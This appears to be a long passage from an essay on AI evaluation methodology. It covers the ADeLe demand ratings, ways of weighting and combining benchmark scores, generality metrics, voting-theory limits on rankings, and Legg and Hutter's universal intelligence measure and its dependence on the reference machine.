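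These ratings form a battery called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels." A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average score on the questions for that scale from 62% to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

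The ratings can also explain why one model gets very different results on benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing. GSM8K and OlymMATH Hard are both described by their makers as tests of mathematical reasoning, but a small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. The model's abilities on three reasoning scales are between 4.2 and 4.5. On these scales, a typical GSM8K question is at level 2 or below, while OlymMATH Hard questions are around level 4 or 5.

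Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple statistical program on the ratings of some questions and the model's results on them. They measured the quality of its predictions by AUROC. If you pick at random one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the AUROC is the probability that the program gave the first a better chance of success. Guessing gives 0.5. The program averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks.

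A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks. On new tasks it reached 0.79, only slightly worse than predictions from the ratings, but the gap was larger on new benchmarks. Training on the ratings took about four seconds for each model, while training the language model took around 300 hours on a graphics processor. These results are the best evidence so far that describing tasks by their demands helps with predictions about untested tasks. They apply much less to open-ended work, because Zhou and colleagues had removed questions without a clear correct answer.

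An advantage of their method over factor analysis is that a model's ability scores don't change when other models join the study. The ADeLe Team adds that scales chosen in advance can include a capability that nearly all models of a generation have or lack, which factor analysis would miss, and can detect a change in the next generation. The scales can also help shorten a battery, and *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose small sets of questions.

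### Where ratings go wrong

An ability score can still depend on which questions the battery contains. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions ADeLe*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes a question that requires level 4 in formal science, such as mathematics, and level 3 in natural science. A model that is excellent at mathematics but knows no natural science would probably fail it. The method counts this as a failure in formal science and leaves the question out when calculating the model's ability in natural science.

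The Policy Lab looked at 21 models and found that the best scored above level 5 on every group of scales. ADeLe has no questions rated above level 5, so any higher score is an extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues also make every curve fall towards zero at level 20, which affects the extrapolation. Measuring strong models reliably therefore requires harder questions.

Each level is meant to correspond to a fixed share of people who can answer its questions, roughly one in ten at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and one in a thousand at level 4. But this is a rule of thumb that Zhou and colleagues haven't calibrated, and one of their examples doesn't fit it. They suggest rating the Sally–Anne test at level 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it, which most children can do by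 about age five. The Policy Lab used international results on 183 school questions to place 13- and 14-year-olds on some of the scales, but it considers estimates for the whole human population too fragile to rely on.

The categories come partly from research on people too. Zhou and colleagues don't assume that abilities go together in machines as they do in people, and they keep two scales apart if many tasks could require a lot of one ability and little of the other. But they require every scale to be understandable to humans, so they would leave out an ability with no human name. Good predictions don't prove that these 18 categories are the right ones. Two other classifications they tried predicted less well, but the ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of categories is "not that relevant" as long as researchers build and test predictive models with them.

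Raters may also assume that a machine will solve a question the way a person would. The Policy Lab gives the example of a question that asks for the distance between two small villages and includes documents from which a careful reader could calculate it. A rater would probably give the question high levels for attention and mathematics. A model that has memorised enough geography could answer without reading the documents, and its success would still raise its attention and mathematics scores.

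## Weighting and combining domain scores

A battery's results form a profile, with one score for each domain. To turn a profile into a single number, a tester has to decide how much each domain counts. The tester must also decide on compensability, which is how far a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another.

Of the two imaginary systems from the start, System A scores 90 on mathematics and 40 on everything else, while System B scores 60 and 80. If mathematics has weight *w* and everything else has weight 1 − *w*, A's total is 90*w* + 40(1 − *w*) and B's is 60*w* + 80(1 − *w*). The choice of weight therefore determines which system ranks higher, with A ahead if *w* is above 4/7, or about 57%, and B ahead if it is below.

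### Equal shares, pay and personal weights

Equal shares, which the AGI Score uses, are the simplest choice, although the result then depends on how the tester has divided the domains.

Another option is to weight tasks by their economic value. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested the employment test, which the AGI Society lists among the proposed tests of AGI. It measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. That share depends on what counts as one job. Suppose one system can replace all 900,000 workers in an occupation that pays $30,000 a year, and another can replace all 100,000 workers in an occupation that pays $300,000. If we count occupations, the systems are tied. If we count workers, the first system scores nine times higher. If we count pay, the second is slightly ahead, with $30 billion a year against $27 billion.

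Current benchmarks of paid work, such as the Remote Labor Index and GDPx, cover only part of the economy. Even a complete list of jobs would give no weight to unpaid work such as caring for a relative. AI could also change weights based on pay. If machines made translation very cheap, people might spend less on it in total, and a system that translates well would then score lower even if its ability had not changed.

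Testers could also let users choose the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a benchmark that keeps a separate error rate for each criterion and lets users request their own weights. To choose between A and B, a user would only have to decide whether mathematics makes up more than 57% of what they need. This works well for someone choosing a product, but it doesn't give everyone a common measure of general ability.

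### Weights that ignore copies of a test

When several tests measure the same skill, a plain average gives that skill extra weight. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method called Nash averaging, which removes this extra weight automatically.

The method derives the weights from a game between two players. One player picks a system and wants a high score, while the other picks a test and wants a low score. Each can pick at random, with any probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. The test picker's equilibrium probabilities become the weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

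For systems A and B, the test picker chooses mathematics with probability 4/7, which gives both systems an expected score of 68.6. With any other probability, one of the systems would score higher. If the battery contains three identical mathematics tests, the 4/7 is split among them and the ratings stay the same. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that testers can therefore include all the tests they have without first removing overlapping ones.

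A weight of 4/7 is also the point at which A and B tie. The test picker looks for the weights that are worst for the best system, so the method tends to produce ties at the top. All the systems that the other player uses in equilibrium get the same rating.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises two more objections. Because copies of a test don't affect the result, a tester can't give an important task more weight. The method can also base its result on only a few tests, however many are available. Suppose we add a very hard test on which A scores 5 and B scores 4. The test picker will always choose it, so A wins by 5 to 4 and none of the other tests count. Rescaling every test so that the better system gets 100 and the worse one gets 0 would prevent this, but then a one-point lead on the hard test would matter as much as a 30-point lead in mathematics.

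### Counting passes

A tester can also count the tasks a system passes instead of adding up scores. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made a bet of this kind in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. At these odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even.

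The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing short biographies without making anything up, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Each counts as one task, so the rule gives equal weight to tasks of very different difficulty. It also allows limited compensation between tasks, since eight passes make up for any two failures.

Brundage wins the bet if "AI systems" can do eight of the tasks. Taken literally, this wording would let him win with eight specialised systems that each do one task, even if none of them is general.

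A pass count can also depend heavily on the pass mark. *A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-5 at 50% or higher in five of the ten domains and at 40% in three more. Lowering the pass mark from 50% to 40% would raise GPT-5's count from five passes to eight, enough to meet an eight-out-of-ten standard.

### Means that penalise weakness

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, keeps the scores but combines them in a way that gives more importance to the low ones. The generalised mean of *n* scores is

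*Mₚ* = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *sₙ*ᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

If *p* is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, strengths make up for less. At *p* = 0 the formula doesn't work directly, so we use the value it approaches, which is the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the scores). At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Here is what happens to two systems with the same arithmetic mean:

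| Two domain scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 | 10 |

Fourati's proposed score is the average of *Mₚ* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which equals half the area under the curve of *Mₚ* over that range. On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%.

The argument for a stricter mean is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, so a severe weakness in one domain can limit the whole system. This is plausible, but the right mean depends on the work. Suppose each score is the probability that a system correctly does the part of a job that needs that ability, independently of the other parts. If each job needs only one ability, picked at random from the ten, the arithmetic mean is the share of jobs the system can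 do. If every job needs all ten abilities, the share is the product of the ten scores, which is the geometric mean to the tenth power. Most real jobs are somewhere in between, and they need different abilities. For example, a system with no long-term memory might translate letters very well but be very bad at running a year-long project.

Fourati also cites the positive manifold, the positive correlations among scores on different cognitive tests, as a sign that human abilities reinforce one another. This is weaker support, because the overlapping mental processes Thomson proposed would produce the same correlations even if no ability limited any other.

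### What one zero does to the score

GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero and leaves the harmonic mean undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by each score. Fourati therefore replaces any score below 0.000001 with that value, and suggests treating it as the smallest competence a test could detect.

The floor has a large effect on the result. GPT-5's published domain scores average 57%, not 58%, and these are the values they give with two different floors:

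| Measure | Floor of 0.000001 | Floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 15% | 39% |
| Average over *p* from −1 to 1 | 23% | 36% |

I can't see a good reason to prefer the floor of 0.000001. A tester would need millions of questions to tell a success rate of one in a million from zero, and no memory test is that long. The floor's effect also depends on the scale. Fourati's formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and on that scale the same floor would give a geometric mean of about 10%, but the published results match a scale from 0 to 1.

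The floor also makes the combined score rise sharply when a domain score first moves above zero. Fourati considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, to 60%, but its average over *p* would jump from 23% to 54%. Such a large gain may be reasonable for memory, which many long tasks need, but the same improvement from zero in any other domain would raise the average just as much, even if that domain hardly matters.

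Dividing the domains more finely produces more zero scores. GPT-4 got full marks in four of the five areas of general knowledge and zero in culture. Its arithmetic mean for the domain is 80%, but its geometric mean is 6.3%. Fourati takes drops like this as evidence that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. A simpler explanation is that the geometric mean is unsuitable for very fine divisions, because if we divided general knowledge into enough topics, every educated adult would score zero on at least one.

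A stricter mean can change a ranking even when there are no zeros. The paper also lists the results of four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% to 56.5%) but a lower geometric mean (40% to 42%). The order changes because GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding what is on a screen, while Claude scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 would be ahead on both means.

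### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati supports the new score by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual reasoning puzzles. GPT-5 scored 10% or 18% on the benchmark, depending on the version of the model. Both results are closer to its new score of 24% than to its old score of 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions, close to its new score of 7%.

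This is very weak evidence. The percentage a model gets on a benchmark depends on how hard the questions are, so an easier benchmark could have supported the arithmetic mean just as well. On GPQA Diamond, for example, GPT-5.1 scored 88.1%. The match with ARC-AGI-2 also disappears in the paper's second example, where Gemini 3 Pro scores 67% on the new measure and 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2.

Later models have done far better on ARC-AGI-2. If a model improves at these puzzles but still can't form lasting memories, its ARC-AGI-2 score will rise, while its score on the new measure will stay low because it gets zero for memory storage. The new measure would have better support if it were shown to predict success on tasks that need several abilities at once more accurately than the arithmetic mean does.

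### Generality as success on easy tasks first

Any mean of raw scores also counts a 70 on an easy test as much as a 70 on a hard one. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) address this in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* by plotting a system's success against task difficulty. They then calculate one number for the level of difficulty the system can reach and another for how reliably it solves tasks below that level.

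Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*.

Its spread is

*S* = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²),

and its generality is 1/*S*. The spread is smallest when all the successes are on the easiest tasks.

Two hypothetical systems attempt tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. The steady system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. The patchy system solves half the tasks at every difficulty, perhaps because it can do everything with numbers and nothing with words. Both have a capability of 5. For the steady system, the integral in the formula for *S* is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. For the patchy system, the integral is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. A system that solved only the tasks above difficulty 5 would also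 have a capability of 5, but a generality of 0.14.

This method has the advantage of not requiring anyone to divide the task space into subdomains. A specialist will fail easy tasks outside its speciality, and these failures increase its spread however the tasks are labelled. But the battery still has to contain some of those tasks. If the patchy system took only tests with numbers, it would look extremely capable.

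High generality also makes a system predictable. If two systems have maximum generality, the more capable one can solve everything the other can.

### People, rats and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to results from people, other animals and machines. To compare tests with different difficulty scales, they used a normalised version of generality, which runs from −1 to 1. A system that does equally well at every difficulty gets 0.

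When 496 people were given 23 maze puzzles, their normalised generality averaged 0.31. About 13% scored below 0, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. No single factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variance in the results, so there was no dominant general factor, but some individuals were still very general. Unlike the g factor, which describes a whole group, normalised generality can describe one person or machine.

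The letter series of the C-test showed the clearest contrast between people and programs. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people. They solved some hard series that followed the type of pattern they handled best but failed on simple series that followed another type, a difference that an average score would not have shown.

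In a test of recognising objects in distorted pictures, people were the most general, followed by one of six neural networks. People and macaques always did fairly well on the easiest pictures, but none of the networks did. But on a set of simple tasks in which players learn from rewards, a basic learning algorithm was about as capable as people and more general.

Ten rats had to remember up to 72 smells, and their generality was low. They made mistakes early but still got some later trials right. Researchers often assume that a rat can remember only a certain number of smells, but success would then have dropped sharply at that number.

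Spearman thought that general ability matters less among the most able people, an idea known as the law of diminishing returns. If something similar held for this metric, more capable systems would be less general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a positive correlation between capability and generality in ten of 13 sets of results. Most of the correlations were small, and the largest, 0.92 for object recognition, may come from how the experiment was set up. These results don't support the law, but they aren't strong evidence that capability and generality rise together.

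The results also depend on how the tester measures difficulty. In one comparison, 419 programs sorted iris flowers into three species. When difficulty depended on how many similar flowers belonged to other species, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32. When it depended on how many questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower, the correlation was 0.11, and a different program was the most general. Low generality can therefore mean that a system performs unevenly, or that the difficulty scale doesn't suit it. The rats, for example, may find some smells much easier to remember than others.

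### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a system should do well on many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent the rest, and that a real capacity called intelligence explains success. They think evaluation needs only the first, which in effect lets researchers make claims about expected skill without assuming an underlying capacity.

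One of their reasons is that the models that do best on ARC-AGI puzzles aren't always the ones people prefer on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. That is a fair criticism of using one kind of puzzle to choose a model, but it doesn't rule out a common ability, since people may vote for an answer because of its style.

Their formal proposal is less convincing. They first define generality as average performance over all tasks, with each task weighted by its probability, so someone still has to choose the weights. Later they reject any measure that depends only on average performance and switch to a measure of spread:

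*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*,

where *h̄* is the average difficulty at which the system succeeds. Dhar and colleagues present this as following the 2021 metric, but it gives very different results. A system that solves only the tasks from difficulty 0 to 5 and one that solves only those from 5 to 10 both have a spread of 3.2, so they count as equally general. A system that solves everything from 0 to 10 has a spread of 9.1, so it counts as only about a third as general as either of them. The 2021 formula avoids both of these results.

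They also claim that testing a model on *n* tasks with *m* questions each gives an error of order 1/√(*nm*) in its average accuracy over all tasks. If that were true, a million questions from a single task would be enough to measure general performance. But adding questions from one task only improves the estimate of the model's accuracy on that task. Estimating its accuracy on other tasks requires testing it on more of them.

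### Tasks as voters

Testers can avoid comparing points on different tests by using only the models' rankings on each test. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. One common method ranks models by win rate, which is how often a model beats other models across the tasks.

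Win rates can change for a strange reason. In this example, based on theirs, three models take nine tasks and then a fourth model joins:

| Number of tasks | Order with three models | Order with four models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, Models 1 and 2 have 10 wins each and Model 3 has 7. After Model 4 is added, Model 1 has 16 wins (the paper mistakenly gives 17), Model 2 has 19 and Model 3 has 9. Model 2 is now ahead of Model 1, although their order on every task is the same as before.

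The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting method can avoid every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt apply his theorem to benchmarks that use only rankings. With at least three models and three tasks, no such benchmark can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces an overall ranking for any possible set of task rankings.
- It puts one model above another if every task does.
- No single task always decides the result.
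- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Win rates violate the last condition. We could meet it by comparing models in pairs and ranking the one that wins on a majority of tasks higher, but this can produce a cycle. In the example, Model 1 beats Model 2 on six tasks, Model 2 beats Model 3 on seven, and Model 3 beats Model 1 on five, so no model ranks first.

Rankings limit the gain from training on one benchmark's data more than averages do. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats such training as a way of manipulating the vote. If a battery averages ten tests, raising one score from 50 to 100 this way adds five points overall, which may be enough to overtake several rivals. In a majority vote, that test is still only one vote out of ten. The disadvantage of rankings is that a tiny lead on a test counts as much as a huge one.

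### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to benchmarks that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt studied these by experiment. They calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order. They searched for the combination of these changes that would alter the overall ranking most, and compared the result with the benchmark's diversity, which is how much the order of the models differs from task to task.

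The more diverse benchmarks were less stable. Across seven real benchmarks and three comparison cases, the correlation between diversity and the disturbance to the ranking was 0.96. OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six tasks, had a diversity of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when at least half of the answers in each task stayed the same, some model could move by 45% of the length of the ranking. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, among 11 benchmarks that use win rates.

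I think it is misleading for Zhang and Hardt to call these changes irrelevant when scores are averaged, because shrinking the gaps on a task affects the ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. The experiment therefore measures how much the choice of weights matters, which has to be more when the tasks rank models differently. Zhang and Hardt also searched for the worst possible change, so their results don't show how much typical changes would move a ranking. The high correlation is probably partly due to two deliberately extreme comparison cases, one with 100 copies of the same task and one with random scores. Choosing weights is still a practical problem, because a battery for general ability needs diverse tasks and nobody knows the right weights.

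Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that real results may never include the combinations that cause cycles. They treat metrics, such as accuracy and speed, as the voters instead of tasks, and describe three patterns that guarantee a consistent ranking by majority. In the first, the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric's ratings peak at one point and decline in both directions. In the second, the metrics agree on how to split the models into better and worse groups. In the third, any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

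In a test on language models' results in 57 academic subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. But most of the comparisons involved only a few models, and the patterns became rarer as the number of models grew. The type of metric also made a big difference. With three measures of accuracy, the ranking was always consistent, which isn't surprising because the measures differed mainly in how strictly they matched the expected answer. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it was consistent 81% of the time.

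A stable ranking is easiest to get when the voters mostly agree, as Zhang and Hardt also found. The same method could use tasks as voters, but a stable ranking would be harder to get from a battery designed to cover very different abilities than from three measures of accuracy.

Gordienko and colleagues also suggest that when the votes form a cycle, testers check whether one model still beats every other. If none does, testers can report the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. On 80 data sets from OpenML, a collection of machine learning results, majority voting gave a consistent ranking for 40, a single winner for another 21, and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19.

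## Weighting every computable task by its simplicity

All of these methods combine scores from tasks that a tester has chosen, so a task that nobody thought of doesn't affect the result. In theory, a measure could avoid this problem by including every possible task, but every system would get the same score if all tasks had the same weight.

### Why equal weights make all systems equal

Suppose a system has to predict three binary digits, and sees each digit after guessing it. One predictor always guesses 0. Another guesses 0 first and then guesses that each digit will be the same as the one before. This is how many guesses they get right on the eight possible sequences:

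| Sequence | Always 0 | Same as before |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 3 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

Both predictors are right in 12 of their 24 guesses, as any other predictor would be. Whatever digits have appeared so far, half of the sequences that begin that way continue with 0 and half with 1, so any guess is right in half of them. Compared with the other predictor, the one that expects repetition gains a total of three points on 011 and 111 and loses a total of three on 010, 100 and 101.

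This is a simple case of the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation methods in 1997. They proved that all methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem is weighted equally.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) gives a proof of a similar result for agents that earn rewards. Its environments have a limited number of internal states and never return to an earlier one. If all environments of the same size have equal weight, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. To see why, take two environments that are identical except for the reward for one action in one state. The agent reaches that state at most once and behaves the same way in both environments until then, so it can't choose that action only in the environment where the reward is higher.

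In such a collection of environments, the past contains no information about the future, so there is nothing to learn. A useful measure has to give more weight to environments with patterns.

### Universal intelligence, term by term

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, do this by favouring simple environments. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and turn it into a formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π:

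Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in *E*.

*V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, as in the lamp game. Without a limit on rewards, a game that gave a million points would outweigh all the others, and a game that never ended could give an infinite total. Legg and Hutter therefore allow only environments whose rewards are never negative and never add up to more than 1. An endless game could give up to 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on.

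A more common solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but that rate would determine how far ahead an agent should plan. If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, an agent has little reason to look more than about 20 rounds ahead. That is enough for noughts and crosses but may not be for other tasks. If the total reward is limited instead, each environment can determine how its rewards are spread over time.

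*E* is the infinite set of all environments that a computer program can simulate, including those that involve chance.

The measure weights each environment μ by 2^(−*K*(μ)), where *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. The measure uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1 and universal intelligence is always between 0 and 1.

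Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. Most people would consider 10 the intelligent answer, and giving simple environments more weight rewards agents for thinking this way.

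A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. It could produce very elaborate observations and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter deliberately base the weights on complexity rather than difficulty, because Occam's razor is about how to explain the environment, not how to succeed in it.

Here is the calculation for two imaginary agents in three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits:

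| Complexity | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Specialist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Plain average** | | **0.47** | **0.53** |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.116** | **0.048** |

The specialist has the higher average, but the learner has more than twice the weighted sum. The specialist's perfect result in the 10-bit environment adds less than 0.001 to its weighted sum. The learner could gain as much by raising its expected reward in the 3-bit environment from 0.8 to 0.808.

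Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank agents that nobody has tested. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it can only play chess and chess is a fairly complex environment. A basic program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, and one that also plans ahead would score higher still. In one of their examples, an agent at a playground slide gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward would stay at the bottom and miss the larger one.

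AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

### A definition that nobody can calculate

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition of intelligence, not a test. They compare it to defining a random sequence as one without any pattern. No one can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for a large number of them. If statisticians defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all but had an obvious pattern.

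This is a good reason not to define general ability as a high score on a particular battery. But a definition is only useful for measurement if we can approximate it. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts a program's running time. One candidate is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) also recommends.

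### A few simple environments dominate

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) estimates that the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight. Many of these would be useless for a test. For example, a very short program can produce an environment that always gives the same observation and reward, but every agent gets the same result in it. The paper adds that a genius who was bad at simple things would get a low score.

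Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. If 95% of the weight is on 16 environments, this is true only of agents whose scores are very close to the maximum. An agent that excelled in those 16 and failed in all the others could still get most of the points.

Hibbard questions whether Occam's razor applies here. It is a reason to prefer short answers, but the environments in a test are the questions, and longer programs are arguably harder questions that should count for more. He accepts that the weights must eventually shrink towards zero if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight. He proposes setting a minimum and a maximum size, which leaves a finite number of environments that a tester can weight in any way.

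### The reference machine

Switching to another reference machine (programming language) changes the complexity of every object by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This hardly matters for very complex objects, but a difference of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

Hibbard shows how to exploit this. Choose any environment, such as chess, and build a machine that follows three rules:

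- If the program is "1", run chess.
- If the program starts with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1, do nothing.
- If it starts with eleven 0s, ignore them and run the rest as an ordinary program.

Chess now has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2. Every other environment needs eleven extra digits, so all the others together weigh less than 1/1,000. Using this trick on the 10-bit environment in the example above raises the specialist's score to about 0.5 and lowers the learner's to about 0.05, which reverses their order.

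*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that even AIXI can do badly. Suppose AIXI's reference machine gives about half the weight to an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows a certain rule, such as "do nothing". If the agent ever breaks the rule, it gets zero reward forever. AIXI will then follow the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Since it can only test for this penalty by breaking the rule, it never learns whether the penalty is real. When scored with an ordinary reference machine, this version of AIXI can come as close to the minimum as we like.

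One can also change the measure while keeping AIXI fixed. Suppose nearly all the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. AIXI then scores almost 0, and an agent that starts differently scores almost 1. For any program, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which its score is almost the highest possible.

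One choice of machine even brings back the no free lunch result. Suppose agents have two possible actions and only the first *m* rounds count. On this machine, every program starts with a key of *m* binary digits, and the machine swaps the agent's two actions in each round where the key has a 1. All the keys have equal weight, so the agent gets the same mixture of results whatever it does. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence, a measure Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective."

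The usual defence is that these machines are bizarre and nobody would choose them. In 2007 Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the order of the agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter also call their machines unnatural, but explain that nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can simulate each other, and proved that his method can't provide it. Another option is to accept only machines that need a short translator to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard machine. The translators for the bad machines can also be short. If AIXI breaks the rule only when it expects a reward below 0.001, translating ordinary programs for the machine with the threat takes no more than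 10 bits.

Hibbard suggests using an ordinary programming language that works with numbers. Short programs in such a language tend to produce environments where similar actions have similar results, as they do in the physical world. This choice is sensible, but it is justified by resemblance to the world we know, and the measure was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

None of these proofs shows that two ordinary programming languages would rank real agents differently. That is a question for experiments.

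### Sampling random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. Their reference machine is based on BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. The test generates a program by picking symbols at random until it reaches an end marker. It then runs the program as an environment and records the agent's reward. After *N* programs, the score is the average:

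(1/*N*) Σ *V̂ᵢ*,

where *V̂ᵢ* is the agent's reward in the *i*th environment.

The formula doesn't include weights because short programs already come up more often. This avoids calculating the complexity of each environment, which is very slow. For the C-test, a set of letter series graded by difficulty, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs.

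The test discards programs that take too long to respond, never read the agent's action or never produce output. It runs each remaining program twice, once with all the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random should average zero. The simplest environments have less influence in this test than in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate. Almost 40% of the programs have ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share have 20 or more. Legg and Veness found many of the 30-symbol environments incomprehensible.

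They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 programs. When each environment lasted 100,000 rounds, the order from worst to best was what they expected:

1. an agent that acts at random
2. one that tracks the average reward for each action but ignores its observations
3. three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation
4. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI.

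In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, but the ranking of the other agents did not change. The results were similar when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols the machine could use or swapped the order of the observation and the reward.

This is some evidence that the choice of machine matters less in practice than in the proofs. But all the variants were versions of one language, and Legg and Veness call the experiment a single data point. Most of the agents were also easy to rank, since several were improved versions of others. A stronger test would use two very different languages and agents with different strengths. Legg and Veness point out that a language suited to handling lists would favour agents that are good with lists, while one based on logical rules would favour other agents.

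### A test that can stop at any time

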